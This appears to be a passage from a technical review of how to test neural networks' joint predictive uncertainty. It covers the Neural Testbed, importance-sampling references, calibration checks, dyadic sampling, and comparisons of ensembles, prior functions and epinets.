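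The Testbed's published averages allow a rough check on sampling error. A single network treats labels as independent, so if test inputs are drawn independently, its expected loss at τ = 10 is exactly ten times its expected loss at τ = 1. Osband and colleagues report that the basic network's loss, averaged over all settings, is 0.129 at τ = 1 and 1.367 at τ = 10. The second figure is 6% higher than ten times the first, presumably because of sampling error.

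### Approximating a missing posterior

When the posterior has no formula, the tester can use a weighted bank of environments drawn from the prior as a reference, such as the 8,192 networks used by Reason and colleagues. If environment k has likelihood L_k, its weight is w_k = L_k / (L_1 + … + L_K). The joint prediction is the weighted average of the K environments' joint probabilities for the whole set of test labels.

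This is importance sampling, a general way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (Bretherton, Bon and colleagues, 2026) explains that it fails when samples rarely fall where the target distribution has much of its probability, because the weights then vary greatly or even have infinite variance. In a belief test, the samples come from the prior and the target is the posterior.

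Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs about exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence of the sampled distribution from the target. For a belief test, D is the information about the environment in the training labels. A bank of 8,192 networks is therefore large enough for a D of up to about ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats. By the result on total error above, the tester can estimate D from a good agent's total loss when it predicts the training labels one at a time. With 24 training labels, as in the experiment by Reason and colleagues, 9.0 nats corresponds to an average loss of 0.375 per label. Their reference had a loss of 0.171 on new inputs after all 24 labels. Its loss on earlier labels would have been higher, so the bank was probably large enough, though perhaps not by much.

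A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals K if all weights are equal and 1 if a single environment has all the weight. Suppose a coin's bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and 100 flips give 50 heads. A bank of 1,000 draws then has an effective sample size of about 175, which is adequate. If the environment has four such coins, and each gives 50 heads in 100 flips, the effective sample size falls to about one. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies this collapse as noise shrinks, the prior widens or the number of dimensions grows.

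The effective sample size depends on a different divergence, chi-square, which is more sensitive to rare, very large weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(D) is never more than the chi-square divergence plus one and can be far less. A bank can therefore pass the exp(D) test and still have a low effective sample size. The diagnostic can also look good when no draw fits the data well, because several poor draws may share the weight evenly. Comparing the predictions of two separate banks is a useful check, since they will differ if either bank has collapsed.

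Subtracting an approximate reference's loss from another agent's loss tends to understate how far that agent is from the posterior. This is because the reference is also an agent that learns from the training data, so on average its loss cannot be lower than the posterior agent's.

### Checks that only test calibration

Many papers report expected calibration error instead of a loss, or alongside one. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines it as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. In the coin example, the posterior agent, the independent agent and the agent that reports the prior all have an error of zero. The overconfident agent has an error of 0.12 because the event it gives an 80% probability happens 68% of the time.

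The Neural Testbed's results show the same weakness. Of the seven agents Osband and colleagues tabulate, the basic network has the lowest calibration error, 0.078. But its KL loss at τ = 10 is 44% higher than that of the agent with the lowest KL loss at both orders, which has a calibration error of 0.082.

Simulation-based calibration checks the agent's distribution over environments instead of its predictions. As Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, the tester takes M draws from the Bayesian software's posterior and ranks the true parameter by counting how many draws fall below it. If the software is correct, all ranks from 0 to M are equally likely. Ranks that pile up at both ends are a sign of overconfidence.

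Software that returns the prior passes because the true parameter is also a draw from the prior, so every rank is equally likely. Modrák and colleagues therefore also rank a quantity that depends on the data, usually the likelihood. In the coin example, the true coin has the higher likelihood 80% of the time, but a draw from the prior is the higher-likelihood coin only half the time. With one draw per simulation and ties broken at random, the true coin ranks above the draw 65% of the time instead of 50%.

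Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. Ranking the likelihood revealed a posterior equal to the prior after a handful of simulations, and a posterior that ignored a single observation after about 20. When the posterior ignored one of 20 observations, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. They also tested a posterior with the right distribution for each mean but no correlation between the two. It passed when they ranked the means separately, but failed when they ranked the sum, the difference or the likelihood. The independent agent makes the same mistake with its coin flips.

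The check must be adapted for neural networks because an agent's weights don't correspond to the environment's, even when both networks have the same shape. The tester can instead rank the environment's probability at a test input among the probabilities given by models drawn from the agent's belief. A single network always fails because all its draws are identical, so the true probability lies above or below all of them unless the network is exactly right.

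### Calibrating the spread as well as the mean

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) extends calibration to agents that report a mean m and a variance σ² for the unknown probability of a label. Among all cases with the same reported m and σ², the true probability should average m and its square should average m² + σ². The paper's second-order calibration error is the sum of the average gaps in these two quantities.

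The tester can estimate the average square from two independent labels for each input. Both labels are "yes" with a probability equal to the square of the true probability, so the tester counts how often that happens. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) had already used such pairs to train networks to estimate their own error. In the coin example, two heads follow a first head 52% of the time. The independent agent's predictions imply 46%, and the gap of 0.058 is its second-order calibration error. Predicting the pair of labels is in effect a joint prediction of order two with a repeated input.

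The method doesn't need a known prior or known probabilities, so it also works on real data with at least two labels per input. But a finite sample may not be enough to estimate the error without further assumptions, because an agent may never report the same pair of numbers twice. Ciosek and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise to the agent's reports, which makes the relation between reports and outcomes smooth enough to fit with polynomials. Their guarantees apply to the agent with the noise added.

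The fitted polynomials can also correct the agent. In one experiment, Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, so their disagreement was only weakly correlated with the true uncertainty (0.10). Correction raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. This shows that the correction works, but it used 20,000 pairs of labels, which could have been used to train better networks instead.

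Hoarau's own proposal, "epistemic calibration", has a similar aim but does not test the spread. It groups cases in which the agent reports the same distribution over probabilities and requires the event's frequency to equal that distribution's mean. Hoarau restates this as a requirement that the distribution's variance equal the average squared distance between the frequency and the individual models' predictions. But that average always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the frequency and the mean. The variance cancels, leaving only a test of the mean, so the independent agent passes even though it puts all its belief on 0.68.

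| Agent | KL loss, τ = 1 | KL loss, τ = 2 | Expected calibration error | Rank check on the bias | Second-order calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior agent | 0.126 | 0.219 | 0 | Passes | 0 |
| Independent flips | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0 | Fails | 0.058 |
| Overconfident | 0.166 | 0.333 | 0.12 | Fails | 0.24 |
| Reports the prior | 0.193 | 0.319 | 0 | Passes | 0 |

The agent that reports the prior scores perfectly on all three calibration checks, including the second-order one, because its mean and variance are correct averages over everything it might have seen. Only the KL loss penalises it for ignoring the data. Calibration checks are still useful because they show which way an agent errs. On single flips, the overconfident agent is 0.040 nats from the posterior agent in KL loss, but an agent that was too cautious could be just as far away. The tester has to compare the overconfident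 agent's 80% with the 68% that actually happened to find the direction of the error.

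## Choosing test inputs that expose missing knowledge

In the coin examples of the last section, every test flip used the same coin, so each flip carried information about the next. The Neural Testbed originally drew each test input independently. This works in two dimensions, because ten random points in a plane usually include some close neighbours. In high dimensions, random inputs are so weakly related that the joint score adds almost no information beyond the marginal score.

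### Why independent inputs lose their power

The posterior agent's KL loss at order τ is the information that the τ test labels carry about the environment. The chain rule for information splits this into one term per label. Write E for the environment and Y₁ to Y_τ for the labels, and take the training data and test inputs as given throughout. Then

loss(τ) = I(Y₁; E) + I(Y₂; E | Y₁) + … + I(Y_τ; E | Y₁, …, Y_{τ−1}).

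The term I(Y₂; E | Y₁) is what the second label adds for someone who already knows the first. If the earlier labels made no difference, each term would on average equal the marginal loss, and the total would be τ times that loss. Earlier labels do make a difference when they help to predict the next one. Since labels are independent given the environment, they lower the term for Y_t by exactly the information they carry about Y_t. Adding up these reductions gives

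τ × loss(1) − loss(τ) = I(Y₂; Y₁) + I(Y₃; Y₁, Y₂) + … + I(Y_τ; Y₁, …, Y_{τ−1}).

An agent that makes the right marginal predictions but treats the labels as independent has a loss of τ × loss(1). The right-hand side is therefore how much correct joint beliefs reduce the loss in the test. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, identify it as the total correlation between the labels. They expect it to be negligible for random batches from curated datasets, because the examples in these datasets are usually as diverse as possible.

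In the bag of M coins described earlier, with uniformly distributed biases and no training data, an agent that independently guesses 50% for every toss has the right marginals but misses that two tosses of the same coin match two thirds of the time. For one such pair, correct beliefs gain only 0.0566 nats over independent guesses.

Ten tosses of coins chosen at random from 1,000 make 45 pairs of tosses, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the same coin. The expected gain is about 45/1,000 × 0.0566, or 0.0025 nats. The independent guesser's loss is 1.931 nats, so the right joint beliefs improve the score by about 0.13%.

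Now toss two coins five times each. For n tosses of one coin, every number of heads is equally likely, so a particular sequence with h heads has probability 1/((n + 1)·C(n, h)), where C(n, h) counts the sequences with h heads. The gain over independent guesses is

n ln 2 − ln(n + 1) − (average of ln C(n, h) over h = 0, …, n).

For n = 5 this is 3.466 − 1.792 − 1.304 = 0.370 nats. Two coins give 0.74 nats, nearly 300 times the gain from ten random tosses.

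Osband and colleagues prove that for τ much smaller than M, the gain from independent sampling is O(τ³/M). Correct beliefs can only help if some coin comes up twice, which happens with probability roughly τ²/(2M), and the gain is then at most τ ln 2. For ten tosses and 1,000 coins, this bound is about 0.31 nats, roughly 120 times the true value, because it assumes a single repeat yields far more than the actual 0.0566 nats. The gain grows like τ²/M in this range. Increasing τ helps only slowly, since the independent guesser's loss grows too. The tester would need about 7,500 tosses to make that loss twice the correct agent's.

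Continuous inputs almost never repeat exactly. Nearby inputs can serve the same purpose as repeats, but they become scarce as the dimension rises. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) had already reported this problem in regression, where the points in random batches were almost uncorrelated, so the marginal predictions almost entirely determined the joint likelihoods. For the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues found that independent sampling was no longer adequate above three input dimensions.

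### One repeated input is too few

One fix is to repeat one input throughout the test set, which Osband and colleagues call monadic sampling. Ten tosses of one coin expose the independent guesser, whose loss is more than twice the correct agent's.

An agent could ignore which coin it is looking at and treat all the coins as sharing one unknown bias, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When the test uses only one coin, this agent makes the same joint prediction as the posterior agent, so it gets the best possible score for every τ. But it would be useless for choosing between coins, because after nine heads from one coin it would give heads a high probability on all the others.

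The expected KL losses for a bag of 1,000 coins, in nats, are as follows.

| Agent | Ten random tosses | One coin, ten tosses | Two coins, five tosses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 1.929 | 0.854 | 1.192 |
| Independent guesses | 1.931 | 1.931 | 1.931 |
| One shared bias | 2.452 | 0.854 | 1.759 |

Random tosses penalise the shared-bias agent for assuming a connection between coins that doesn't exist, but they barely penalise the independent guesser for missing the connection between tosses of the same coin. Tosses of a single coin penalise the independent guesser but barely penalise the shared-bias agent. Only the test with two coins clearly separates the correct agent from both.

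Methods that use two labels for a single input, such as the one in *Experts Don't Cheat*, have the same limitation. They can measure a network's uncertainty about that input, but not whether it has learned how different inputs are related. Their advantage is that they work for networks that can't express a joint distribution across inputs.

### Dyadic sampling

Dyadic sampling applies the two-coin idea to any input distribution. Osband and colleagues build each test set as follows.

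1. Draw two inputs independently from the usual input distribution. These are the anchor points.
2. Fill each of the τ places in the test set with one of the two anchors, chosen at random with equal probability.
3. Let the environment label each place separately, so that an anchor can receive different labels in different places.
4. Compute the KL loss of the agent's joint prediction for all τ labels.

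The tester then averages over many pairs of anchors. With τ = 10, a typical set contains several copies of each anchor, and only one set in 512 contains copies of just one anchor. Correct beliefs about the bag of coins gain an average of 0.77 nats over independent guesses. This is slightly more than with an even split, because doubling the number of tosses more than doubles the gain.

Polyadic sampling generalizes dyadic sampling from two anchors to κ. Monadic sampling is the case κ = 1, and the method approaches independent sampling as κ grows. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) still uses dyadic sampling with ten labels because the number of independent inputs needed to distinguish joint predictions becomes impractical as the dimension grows.

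### A test with logistic regression

Osband and colleagues checked these arguments in the logistic-regression experiment mentioned earlier, which has no training data. Each input x and the environment's weight vector φ consist of D independent standard normal numbers. The probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−φ·x/ρ)) with temperature ρ = 0.01, so the sign of φ·x almost always decides the label. They compared three agents.

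- The uniform agent gives each label a probability of 50%, independently of the others.
- The marginal agent draws one number λ from a standard normal distribution for the whole test set and replaces φ·x with λ times the length of x. Its predictions for single labels are correct, but it expects all the labels in a set to agree.
- The prior agent draws its weights from the same distribution as φ, so here it is the posterior agent.

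Testing on ten independent inputs in more than 100 dimensions did not distinguish the uniform agent from the prior agent. Monadic sampling did not distinguish the marginal agent from the prior agent. Dyadic sampling correctly ranked the prior agent above both other agents at every dimension tested.

A short calculation reproduces this pattern for D = 100 and τ = 10, ignoring the slight label noise. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.1 in magnitude, so knowing one label shifts the probability of the other from 50% to about 53%. Using this information lowers the prior agent's loss by 0.002 nats per pair on average, or about 0.09 nats for all 45 pairs. The uniform agent's loss is 6.9 nats, so the prior agent's advantage is only 1.3%.

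With dyadic sampling, only the two anchors' labels are uncertain, so the prior agent's loss falls to 2 ln 2, or 1.4 nats. The uniform agent's loss is still 6.9 nats. The marginal agent's loss is about 7.2 nats, because the two anchors have different labels half the time and it assigns that outcome almost no probability.

Osband and colleagues also tried to fix independent sampling by raising τ. In five or more dimensions, even 10,000 independent inputs did not bring the prior agent's measured loss down to half the uniform agent's, whereas ten inputs were enough with dyadic sampling. They conclude that the τ needed with independent sampling grows exponentially with the dimension.

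The exact losses would be very different at τ = 10,000. A linear rule in five dimensions can label 10,000 points in at most about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways, so without label noise the prior agent's true loss cannot exceed about 34 nats, while the uniform agent's is about 6,900. The problem is probably the sampling estimate. Osband and colleagues approximated the joint predictions with 10,000 draws from the agent's belief. In five dimensions, the closest of 10,000 random rules still mislabels about 5% of the inputs, and at ρ = 0.01 each mistake typically adds more than ten nats to the loss. The measured loss is therefore thousands of nats, even though the prior agent's belief is exactly right.

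Independent inputs therefore fail for two reasons. Ten labels contain too little information about each other, and although 10,000 contain plenty, the tester cannot measure it with a feasible number of draws. *Epistemic Neural Networks* gives a similar reason for dyadic sampling, namely that the computation needed for testing grows exponentially in τ. Using two anchors also avoids the second problem, because a few thousand draws are enough when only two labels are uncertain.

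### What pairs can miss

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that dyadic sampling is a heuristic and that one can design agents that do very well on pairs but very badly on large sets of independent inputs.

Three inputs are enough to construct such an agent. Suppose that A, B and C each have a fixed label, yes or no, and that the number of yes labels is always even. This leaves four possible patterns, all equally likely. An agent that considers all eight patterns equally likely still predicts the labels of any two inputs as well as possible, however often they repeat, so it gets the best possible dyadic score. But the labels of A and B determine the label of C, and this agent would still assign a 50% probability to yes for C after learning the other two.

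Osband and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, and they use Gaussian processes to support the claim. A Gaussian process is determined by its mean at each input and its covariance for each pair of inputs. So if an agent's belief is also a Gaussian process and its predictions are right for every pair, they must be right for larger sets too. The argument holds only if τ is large enough for the noisy labels to reveal the underlying values. Very wide random networks are close to Gaussian processes before training, but the exact posterior after seeing class labels is not Gaussian, so the argument is only suggestive for the Neural Testbed.

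The more practical weakness is probably that an agent can score well in high dimensions largely by handling exact repeats correctly. In the logistic-regression test with D = 100, an agent that gives identical inputs identical labels but treats different inputs as unrelated has a dyadic loss only about 0.002 nats above the prior agent's. *Epistemic Neural Networks* raises the possibility of a "cheating" agent that exploits the repeats, and proposes augmented dyadic sampling as a remedy. For photographs, this means randomly cropping and flipping each copy of an anchor while keeping its label. The losses rose, but the comparison between agents stayed much the same.

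A synthetic test can go further, because the environment supplies the right probabilities for any altered input. For example, the tester could draw the second anchor near the first. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.9 in the logistic-regression test, their labels share 0.28 nats of information instead of 0.002, and an agent that recognises only exact copies loses those 0.28 nats.

### Larger sets and other alternatives

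Adding anchors is the most direct extension. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) tests two to five anchors on CIFAR100, an image dataset with 100 classes. It compares two ways of approximating the uncertainty in a trained network's weights with a Gaussian distribution. KFAC simplifies the covariance between weights, while the paper's own method draws samples without that simplification. The scores are joint log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

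| Anchors (κ) | Labels per set (τ) | KFAC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | −4.92 | −5.14 |
| 3 | 20 | −10.83 | −10.77 |
| 4 | 30 | −19.02 | −18.04 |
| 5 | 40 | −29.40 | −26.75 |

KFAC leads on pairs of anchors but falls clearly behind on sets of four or five, so a tester who used only dyadic sampling would have picked the wrong method for larger sets. The number of labels, τ, rises with the number of anchors, κ, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the reversal. Rerunning it with τ fixed would answer this.

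Using more anchors need not take much more computation. When each image has one fixed label, Antorán and colleagues evaluate a model once per anchor and multiply the log probability by the number of copies, so the amount of computation depends on κ, not τ. In a synthetic test with noisy labels, the tester can also evaluate the model once per anchor, then multiply each label's log probability by the number of times the anchor received that label.

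Wang and colleagues use different but strongly related inputs instead of repeating the same ones. A reference model picks the most correlated points to form sets of five. Before scoring, they replace every model's predicted means and variances with the reference model's, so that only the predicted correlations affect the result. When the data come from a known Gaussian process, they can also compare a model's correlations directly with the true ones. Models that did better on this comparison also tended to choose more useful training points (correlation 0.76). The method addresses the weakness of exact repeats, but it applies to numerical labels with Gaussian predictions, and the tester has to score the means and variances separately.

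Kirsch and colleagues object that dyadic sampling essentially measures only whether a model can update on two fixed examples at a time. They prefer sequences of inputs whose labels should change the model's predictions the most. The tester conditions the model's joint predictions on these labels using Bayes' rule, then compares the result with the predictions of a model retrained on the same labels.

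Their first experiment used handwritten digits and networks with dropout, which express uncertainty by randomly switching off units. Retraining with five additional digits from an informative sequence raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on average, while updating on the same digits with Bayes' rule lowered it by 5.7. Updating on randomly chosen digits made no difference on average. The test seems demanding, but it may partly measure the same sampling problem as the 10,000 inputs above. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that simple sampling is not feasible with so many weights. In a small synthetic environment, the tester could use the exact posterior as the standard instead of a retrained network.

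*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, 2026) does not use joint predictions. It scores an uncertainty estimate by how well it identifies the inputs where a predictor's error most exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Researchers can compute this excess error in any synthetic test with an exact posterior or known label probabilities. The score considers one input at a time, so it cannot replace a test of how labels depend on each other. Paplhám also finds that the best method for estimating uncertainty differs between this task, active learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and concludes that researchers should state which decision the estimate is meant to support.

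## Comparing agents trained on one finite dataset

To score a joint prediction, the tester draws many models from the agent's belief and averages the probabilities they give. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, so an agent needs a source of randomness to produce different models. Osband and colleagues compared seven agents in the Neural Testbed that differ mainly in this source. They also tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and a Gaussian process on learned features, but left these out of the main comparison because they performed worse.

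### Where the sampled models come from

The basic agent is a single network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Training minimises log loss plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Every model drawn from this agent is the same network, so the agent treats labels as independent.

A deep ensemble consists of several such networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Each member is one sampled model. Osband and colleagues tried up to 100 members and found that any gain from using more than ten was within the margin of error.

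Dropout switches off random units during both training and testing. Each pattern of missing units gives one model, and the tester has to hold the pattern fixed across all τ inputs, or the labels will look independent. The method's weakness is that the dropout rate sets the spread of the models, regardless of how much data there is. Suppose a model has one input and one weight, predicts a number, and drops the weight half the time, doubling it otherwise to keep the average the same. The weight that minimises squared error is half the mean label. The model therefore predicts the mean label half the time and zero the other half, whether it was trained on ten labels or ten million. A network with many units can reduce this effect, but nothing makes the spread shrink with more data as a posterior's would.

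Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. Training balances the fit to the data against a penalty for moving away from a prior over the weights. To sample a model, one draws each weight independently from its own Gaussian, so the samples miss the correlations that arise when weights compensate for each other. Reason and colleagues give an example with a straight line fitted to five points between x = 4 and x = 6. A higher intercept with a lower slope fits about as well, so the two have a posterior correlation of −0.97. The independent approximation that this training aims for has the right means, but its standard deviations are only √(1 − 0.97²), or about 0.24, times the correct ones.

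Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling adds noise to training so that the weights keep moving instead of settling. One step changes the weights θ to

θ + (ε/2) ∇ log p(θ | data) + √ε ξ,

where ε is the step size, ξ is a vector of standard normal numbers, and a random batch of examples supplies an estimate of the gradient. With small steps and a long enough run, the network spends time in each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Osband and colleagues ran 500,000 steps, discarded the first 100,000 and saved every thousandth network after that, which leaves about 400 sampled models.

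A hypermodel learns how a network's weights depend on a random index z, a short list of Gaussian numbers. In the linear version, the weights are a + Bz, where training fits the vector a and the matrix B. Each draw of z then gives a complete network. The hypermodel in the Neural Testbed also adds a fixed random function to its output. The last of the seven agents, the ensemble with prior functions, adds a separate fixed random function to each member's output.

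### Results in two dimensions

In 2022, Osband and colleagues published these average KL losses over all settings of the generator.

| Agent | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 10, relative to single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 | 0.99 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 | 0.99 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 | 1.01 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 | 0.81 |
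| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 | 0.74 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 | 0.69 |

The agents predict single labels nearly equally well, with accuracies between 79.0% and 79.6%. When predicting ten labels jointly, three of the most popular methods for estimating uncertainty do no better than a single network that doesn't estimate it. Three agents do better, mostly because of their beliefs about how labels depend on each other. The ensemble with prior functions has the same marginal loss as the single network, so its entire 26% advantage comes from those beliefs. Langevin sampling has a 31% advantage, of which about 5 percentage points come from better marginal predictions.

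Langevin sampling needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other competitive agents, even on these tiny problems. When performance is plotted against training time, the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions seem to offer a better tradeoff between the two.

### How prior functions keep an ensemble uncertain

A regression with two weights shows why the plain ensemble does poorly, even though its purpose is to produce networks that disagree. Both weights have a standard normal prior, and the label noise has variance 1. Nine training examples all have the input (1, 0), so they give information only about the first weight. The exact posterior variance is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 for the first weight and still 1 for the second.

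An ensemble with weight decay fails completely here because squared error plus the penalty has a single minimum, and every member converges to it whatever its initial weights. Without weight decay, training never changes the second weight, so the members' predictions differ by an amount that depends on how the network was initialised. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) reports this dependence for inputs away from the training data, where the ensemble's variance is right only if the initial weights have the same scale as the prior.

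A prior function is a deliberate source of disagreement between members. Each member is the sum of a trained part and a fixed part drawn from the prior, and weight decay applies only to the trained part. Let p be a member's fixed value for a weight. For the second weight, training leaves the trained part at zero, so the total stays at p and has the correct variance of 1 across members. For the first weight, the total is (9 × the mean label + p)/10. Its variance is only 0.01, because all the members fit the same nine noisy labels. If each member instead trains on its own copy of the labels, with fresh noise of variance 1 added to each label, the variance rises by 9/100 to exactly 0.1.

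| Method | Variance of first weight (nine examples) | Variance of second weight (no data) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | 0 | Variance of initial weights |
| With prior functions | 0.01 | 1 |
| With prior functions and noisy labels | 0.1 | 1 |

Deep networks have many minima, so members of a real ensemble differ, though apparently not by enough. Osband and colleagues plotted several members of each kind of ensemble on one testbed problem. The ensembles' average predictions mostly agreed, but the plain ensemble's members had similar class boundaries, while the boundaries of members with prior functions varied.

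More training can also nearly eliminate disagreement among the agents. In one experiment in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats regardless of training length, but with more training, the estimate from an ensemble of eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats.

For class labels, the usual counterpart of adding noise is the bootstrap, in which each ensemble member omits or reweights a random selection of the training examples. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) find in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that prior functions can greatly improve joint predictions, and that the bootstrap helps further if the noise level varies across inputs. This fits the regression example, since prior functions matter most where there are no data and the bootstrap matters where the data are noisy.

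It also suggests why prior functions remain useful with larger training sets as the input dimension D grows. With fewer than D examples, a linear model has no data in some directions. With many more than D examples, the uncertainty left in a typical prediction has a variance of about Dσ²/T, where σ² is the noise variance and T is the number of examples. T must therefore grow in proportion to D to keep this variance constant. In the Neural Testbed, prior functions stopped helping at about 30 examples in two dimensions, which scales to about 1,500 examples in 100 dimensions. The true figure is probably higher, because an agent must also learn the curved boundaries of a random network.

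### Results in 100 dimensions

Osband and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100-dimensional inputs. Neither marginal predictions nor predictions at ten independent inputs clearly separated the agents, though some of the more elaborate methods now had lower marginal loss than the single network. No agent's accuracy differed significantly from the single network's. The agents differed greatly under dyadic sampling, which repeats two random inputs, and ranked in much the same order as in the two-dimensional test with ten independent inputs.

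Dyadic sampling showed that prior functions still help ensembles in higher dimensions, which rules out explaining the original table as a benefit limited to two-dimensional problems. The benefit had seemed to vanish in higher dimensions when Osband and colleagues tested both kinds of ensemble with independent inputs only, because those inputs no longer revealed it.

### The epinet

An ensemble of 100 networks takes 100 times the memory of one, which is impractical for large models. The epinet, introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, is a small network that one attaches to an ordinary "base" network. It takes a random index z together with some of the base network's internal features, and its output is added to the base network's raw output:

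output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(features, z) + prior(x, z).

The prior part has fixed random weights and has the same role as a prior function in an ensemble. To sample a model, the tester draws z once and uses it for all τ inputs. The base network runs only once per input, however many values of z the tester draws.

Training uses ordinary log loss on single labels, but the model can still learn joint predictions because the output of its fixed part changes with z. At a training input, the learned part must cancel this change to fit the label for every z. Far from the training data, the loss does not force this cancellation, so the predictions continue to vary with z. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) gives the same reason for using frozen prior functions, which is that a loss on single labels reduces epistemic uncertainty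 only near the training data.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* proves that in linear regression with Gaussian noise, the epinet's distribution converges to the exact posterior as the index z gets longer. The proof requires adding a random perturbation that depends on z to each training label. These perturbations correspond to the noisy labels in the regression example above. The theorem does not cover the version run on the Neural Testbed, because that version used log loss without perturbations.

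That version had an index of eight numbers, a learned part with two hidden layers of 15 units, and a prior part made of eight tiny networks. For two-dimensional inputs, the whole agent has about 4,700 weights, 2,800 of them in the base network. An ensemble of 100 base networks has 280,000. *Epistemic Neural Networks* plots the scores without tabulating them. In the plots, the epinet's marginal loss is similar to that of the other agents, and its joint loss is much lower than that of a plain ensemble with 100 members. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) ran the test over ten random seeds and found that the epinet matched large ensembles on joint predictions with orders of magnitude less computation.

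An epinet can also be added to a network that is already trained. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Epistemic Neural Networks* froze the weights of a trained image classifier and trained only the epinet, with a tenth as many passes through the data as the classifier had needed. The combined model beat an ensemble of 100 classifiers on dyadic log loss, and its marginal loss hardly changed.

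### Auditing the comparison

As noted earlier, the single network's loss at τ = 10 is 6% above the expected ten times its marginal loss. The plain ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop, which behave almost like single networks here, show an excess of 5 to 7%. With 1,000 test labels on each of 210 problems, chance in the labels should account for only a percent or two, so the marginal and τ = 10 losses may come from separately drawn problems.

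A shared excess like this has little effect on comparisons within a column but distorts comparisons across columns. The ensemble with prior functions is 26% below the single network with the same marginal loss, but only 21% below ten times its own marginal loss.

#### Tuning on the test

Osband and colleagues chose each agent's settings to minimise its marginal loss plus a tenth of its loss at τ = 10, both measured on the testbed. The best score among many settings tried on the same problems is partly luck, and an agent with more settings has more chances of a lucky score. A full grid of the values they list has 14 combinations for the single network, 24 for Langevin sampling, 70 for the plain ensemble, 150 for the ensemble with prior functions, 240 for dropout, 480 for the hypermodel and 1,728 for Bayes by Backprop. Lucky tuning does not explain the ranking, because Bayes by Backprop came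 last with the most combinations and Langevin sampling came first with the second fewest.

This luck could still matter for smaller differences, and it is easy to avoid with a synthetic generator. Reason and colleagues tuned their models on 64 separate environments and scored them on others. This removes the luck but leaves a subtler advantage, because settings tuned on any sample from the generator contain information about the prior.

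The scale of the prior functions is the clearest case. In the regression example, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the ensemble's would be 0.81 nats if the fixed values for the second weight had half the right standard deviation, and 0.32 nats if they had double. The agent could not learn the right scale from any amount of training data of the form (1, 0). A search over many environments finds it easily because the tester sees a new second weight in each one.

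The Neural Testbed's ensemble has much of this knowledge built in, because its prior functions come from the generator. Osband and colleagues multiplied these functions by 3/√ρ, where ρ is the temperature. If the functions are the generator's raw outputs, before division by ρ, the multiplier that matches the generator is 1/ρ.

| Temperature ρ | Multiplier used (3/√ρ) | Multiplier matching the generator (1/ρ) |
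|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 2 |

The match is nearly exact at the middle temperature and off by a factor of two or three at the others. Someone with a real dataset would not know ρ or the right family of functions. The hypermodel's prior functions had a similar form and also used ρ.

The epinet's results depend on the same choice. *Epistemic Neural Networks* roughly tuned the scale of the prior part and the weight decay to the amount of data and the noise in each problem setting. With everything else fixed, smaller scales gave better marginal predictions, but scales that were too small or too large made joint predictions worse. Tuning the scale on marginal loss alone would therefore lead towards too little disagreement.

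Prior knowledge can legitimately come from outside the training dataset. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* points out that pretraining can give a network a meaningful prior over functions. A fair test of such a method would pretrain the network on one set of problems and score it on another, with the relation between the two sets treated as part of the experiment.

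#### What the comparison isolates

Osband and colleagues describe the two ensembles as identical apart from the prior functions, but the settings they list also differ slightly in other ways. The search for the ensemble with prior functions included two kinds of bootstrap, which the plain ensemble never had, and a narrower range of weight decay. The effect of prior functions is large and has a clear mechanism, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of these differences. Measuring its exact size would mean running all four combinations of prior functions and bootstrap.

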